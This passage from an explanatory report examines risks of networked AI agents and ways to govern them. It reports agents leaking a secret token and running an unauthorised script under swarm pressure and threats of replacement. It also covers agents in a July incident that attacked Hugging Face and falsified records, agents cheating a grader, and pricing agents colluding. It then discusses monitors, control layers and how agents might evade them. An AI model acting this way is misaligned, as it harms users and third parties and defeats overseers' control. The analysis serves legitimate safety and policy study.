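Real copies of a model probably belong somewhere in the middle column, which has a good deal of both problems. A single large machine is like the identical agents in that a flaw in its training affects everything it does. But it may also make random slips, and if it handles 100 separate requests, it has 100 chances to make one.

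These figures apply only to accidents. An attacker can practise on one copy, as with the bank's two approvals, so the chance of total failure becomes the chance that the attacker finds an input that works.

### Faults that pass between agents

Agents that don't start with a common fault can acquire one from each other. AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, tested part of this process in November 2026. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* and HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describe the test. Coding agents running on nine models had to repair a broken pricing service. Each held a secret token that it had been explicitly told not to share, and could visit a forum with 24 other agents. The forum had the solution, but its members demanded that newcomers post their tokens and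 run an installation script before getting help.

| Where the agent looked for help | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with the swarm, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |

When the researchers told agents that failure would lead to their replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. In another 49 runs, the instructions did not mention the forum. Most agents found and opened it anyway, and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

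The main comparison doesn't show how much the size of the swarm mattered, because the swarm's agents also demanded a password before answering questions, which rarely happens on an ordinary help forum. That demand may explain much of the difference. Testing a forum where only one agent made the same demand would separate the two effects.

Results also varied widely by model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Providers' content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the overall percentages depend partly on which models finished their trials.

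AE Studio measured whether a swarm can compromise a newcomer. For a fault to spread further, the newcomer would have to compromise others. An outbreak keeps growing only if each compromised agent passes the fault to more than one new agent on average. If 24% of the agents approached give in, each compromised agent would need to approach at least five. If the operator limits each agent to three contacts, each compromised agent would pass the fault to 0.72 others on average, and an outbreak that began with one agent would reach, on average, fewer than four in total before it died out.

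This estimate is probably too high in one respect, since a lone agent is likely to be less persuasive than a forum of 24. But the limit works only if agents can't find contacts their operator didn't choose. A public board, or a shared store like the one in the July attack, lets one message reach hundreds of readers, so even a very low success rate can sustain the spread.

Encouragingly for overseers, the agents in the test usually admitted what they had done when asked, though few volunteered it. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token to join the forum, 8 told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered the information and 109 admitted it when asked. (These counts must include runs beyond the 181 main trials, because 15% of 181 is only 27.) Asking agents what they did takes little effort, but it would be less reliable with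 agents like those in July, some of which falsified their records.

### Who answers for harm

When one company runs one machine, an injured person knows whom to approach first, although the company may blame a user or a supplier. In a network, every agent may have contributed to the injury through a step that was harmless by itself. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". Tracing a result to the decisions that caused it is difficult even within one agent, and harder across many.

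Company law already has a partial solution. A court can hold a firm liable as a single legal person without deciding which employee was at fault. The same approach suits ten accounting agents that belong to one company. It helps less with the two lamp shops, whose agents have different owners and never made an agreement. Competition law has traditionally distinguished between an agreement to fix prices and similar behaviour without one, and *Institutional AI* cites legal scholars who think pricing programs make the evidence for that distinction less clear.

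*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats ownership as the central issue. It sorts networks by how much common authority their members have.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation's agents process insurance claims | That organisation, alone |
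| Federated governance | Several organisations' agents use a marketplace with agreed rules | The organisations together, under those rules |
| Open environments | Agents meet strangers on the public internet | No central authority, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action |

At each step, the organisation that deployed the agent has less control. It can rewrite the instructions of all its own agents, but it can only refuse to deal with a stranger's. Reid and colleagues set out who can act on each risk and describe the gap where no existing body can, but they make no policy recommendations. Their framework covers who has the power to prevent harm, not who has a duty to pay for it. A marketplace might be best placed to block a dangerous agent while the law holds the agent's owner liable.

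On this point, a network is clearly worse than a single machine only when it crosses organisational boundaries. The approximately 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one developer, and California has not treated their number as an obstacle.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

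IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two legal claims. California accuses OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of allowing agents into other people's systems without permission. The state also asks the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, arguing that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. Both claims concern how the company ran its tests, so neither seems to depend on which agent did what.

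California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and surrender any profits from it, and to impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for every violation the state proves. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. The figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

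OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation and the stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. No court had ruled on any of these allegations when the state filed the case.

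### Added dangers, mutual checks or one system

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what a network is, and therefore about how much it should worry anyone.

Hammond and colleagues hold that networks add dangers. Each member can still misbehave in every way it could alone, and contact between members creates further ways to fail. Besides miscoordination, conflict and collusion, they list seven risk factors:

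- some agents have information that others lack;
- effects travel through the connections between agents;
- competition selects for some kinds of agent over others;
- feedback between agents makes a system unstable;
- agents can't make promises that others can rely on;
- goals or abilities emerge that belong only to the group;
- attackers gain openings that a single system wouldn't offer.

Tests of one agent would reveal few of these, which is why a group of safe members may not be safe.

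A critic can reply that this list includes the risks a network adds but not the ones it reduces. Compared with one machine of equal power, a network loses time to messages and disputes, and a harmful plan needs more parts to cooperate. The list also omits how often each failure occurs. This is a good objection to the claim that networks are more dangerous overall, but it matters less to a company about to add nine agents to the one it has, because it will have the new risks on top of the old ones.

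Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal for many narrow AI services supports a more hopeful view of networks. A service that only translates contracts has no access to bank accounts and no goal that emptying one would serve. Other services can check its work, and a harmful plan that needs five services to cooperate fails if any one of them exposes it.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents will check one another without being told to. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked on mathematical problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of every successful submission. Cheating emerged after one agent found a flaw in the grading system, and other agents later challenged it, both without outside intervention. The veto on an email during the July attack is a similar case.

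However, a check protects people only if its findings reach someone who can act. The July veto stopped one email but not the attack, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents told OpenAI what was going on. The DeepMind agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody actively monitored it. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may also share the fault it is supposed to catch. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for services that differ in design, have narrow access and report to people who read the reports. Most agent teams that companies sell today don't meet those conditions, since a typical team is made up of copies of one model with broadly similar tools.

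Other writers regard a network that coordinates well enough as one system. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "collective AGI" for a large group of copies working together, and David Scott Krueger's comparison with a hive that has one mind suggests the same view. On this view, if copies share weights, memory and an aim, and respond to one another faster than any person can intervene, the number of machines is an engineering detail, like the number of chips in a data centre. A safety team should then assess what the whole group can do, and would gain little by certifying its members separately. Hugging Face's defenders saw "an agent" and had no practical reason to care how many there were.

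But similar agents can still stop acting together under pressure. The July agents mostly ran on one model and shared a board, yet each had its own task, budget and record. One withdrew from a risky plan to protect its own score, and another did not want to join the attack. An overseer can use these divisions to isolate one copy, close a channel, or question several copies separately and compare their answers, which is not possible with a single instance. The one-system view may become closer to true as coordination improves, but a developer that already treats today's groups as single systems would give up some of its best means of control.

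### Safeguards for the group

Security measures around each agent may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent another incident like the July attack as agents become more capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection to govern the group as well as its members.

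The proposed outer structure is a controlled market in which agents trade services. Agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people check consequential actions before they take effect. Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, which would make it easier to establish who is responsible for harm. An agent may have to deposit money before it accepts risky work, and it loses the deposit if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Small fees discourage behaviour that takes one agent little effort but burdens the rest. A charge for each request, for example, would have given the Claude agents a reason not to flood their job queue. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity that rises suspiciously fast, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges during a crash.

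The remaining layers cover the agents, monitoring and the law. An agent must pass tests and have a reliable off switch before it can enter the market. Monitors look for unusual patterns across the group, such as a cluster of agents that gains abilities and resources together. Laws and insurers attach costs to harm, and limits on computing power prevent any one group of agents from dominating the others.

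Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single layer will be sufficient and rely on the layers failing in different ways. If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get past all four. If all four miss the same attacks, 10% get through. A system that uses copies of one model as its monitor, judge and gatekeeper could have a miss rate closer to 10% than its designers expect.

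The proposal's designers acknowledge other weaknesses. A market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but they could also escape through any connection that lets them do so. The agents could produce more requests than human reviewers can check. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. A person or the agents themselves could capture the central controls and turn them off or use them as a weapon. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the measures as undeveloped and report no test of the whole design.

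*Institutional AI* takes the same approach in a form that is easier to test. It centres on a governance graph, a published set of rules that specifies the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves it between them, the penalties, and how it returns to good standing. A program called the Oracle turns public evidence into cases. Another, the Controller, applies only the penalties that the rules list and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. Neither program rewrites what an agent proposes to do; the system is meant to make obedience the agent's best option.

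Its experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. In an invented example of the temptation, two firms can both make lamps and chairs at a cost of 10 per item, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity of that product on sale.

| Arrangement | Price of each product | Each firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms make both products | 40 | 1,800 |
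| One makes only lamps, the other only chairs | 55 | 2,025 |

When the firms divide the market, each earns an extra 225 and customers pay 15 more per item. If the Oracle detects this half the time, a fine of more than 450 makes it unprofitable on average.

In the experiment, language models ran the two firms under three sets of conditions, with 90 runs of each. Some pairs of firms used the same model and others used different ones. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. With the governance graph, severe collusion occurred in 5 of the 90 runs.

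This is good evidence that penalties can succeed where instructions fail, at least with two sellers whose market behaviour is public. The July agents would be a much harder case, because they communicated through something nobody was monitoring as a communication channel, and altered some of the evidence that an Oracle would need. The researchers also tested their own design, so a trial in which someone else's agents try to defeat it would be more convincing.

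The two proposals differ on how much agents should know about the system that polices them. *Institutional AI* publishes its rules and penalties, while Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring, since agents that know a threshold can stay just below it. But secrecy also carries a risk. The July agents didn't know how the scorer worked, and most of those whose reasons METR examined joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to find out. Tax authorities handle a similar problem by publishing the rules and fines but not whom they will audit, and a market for AI agents could do the same.
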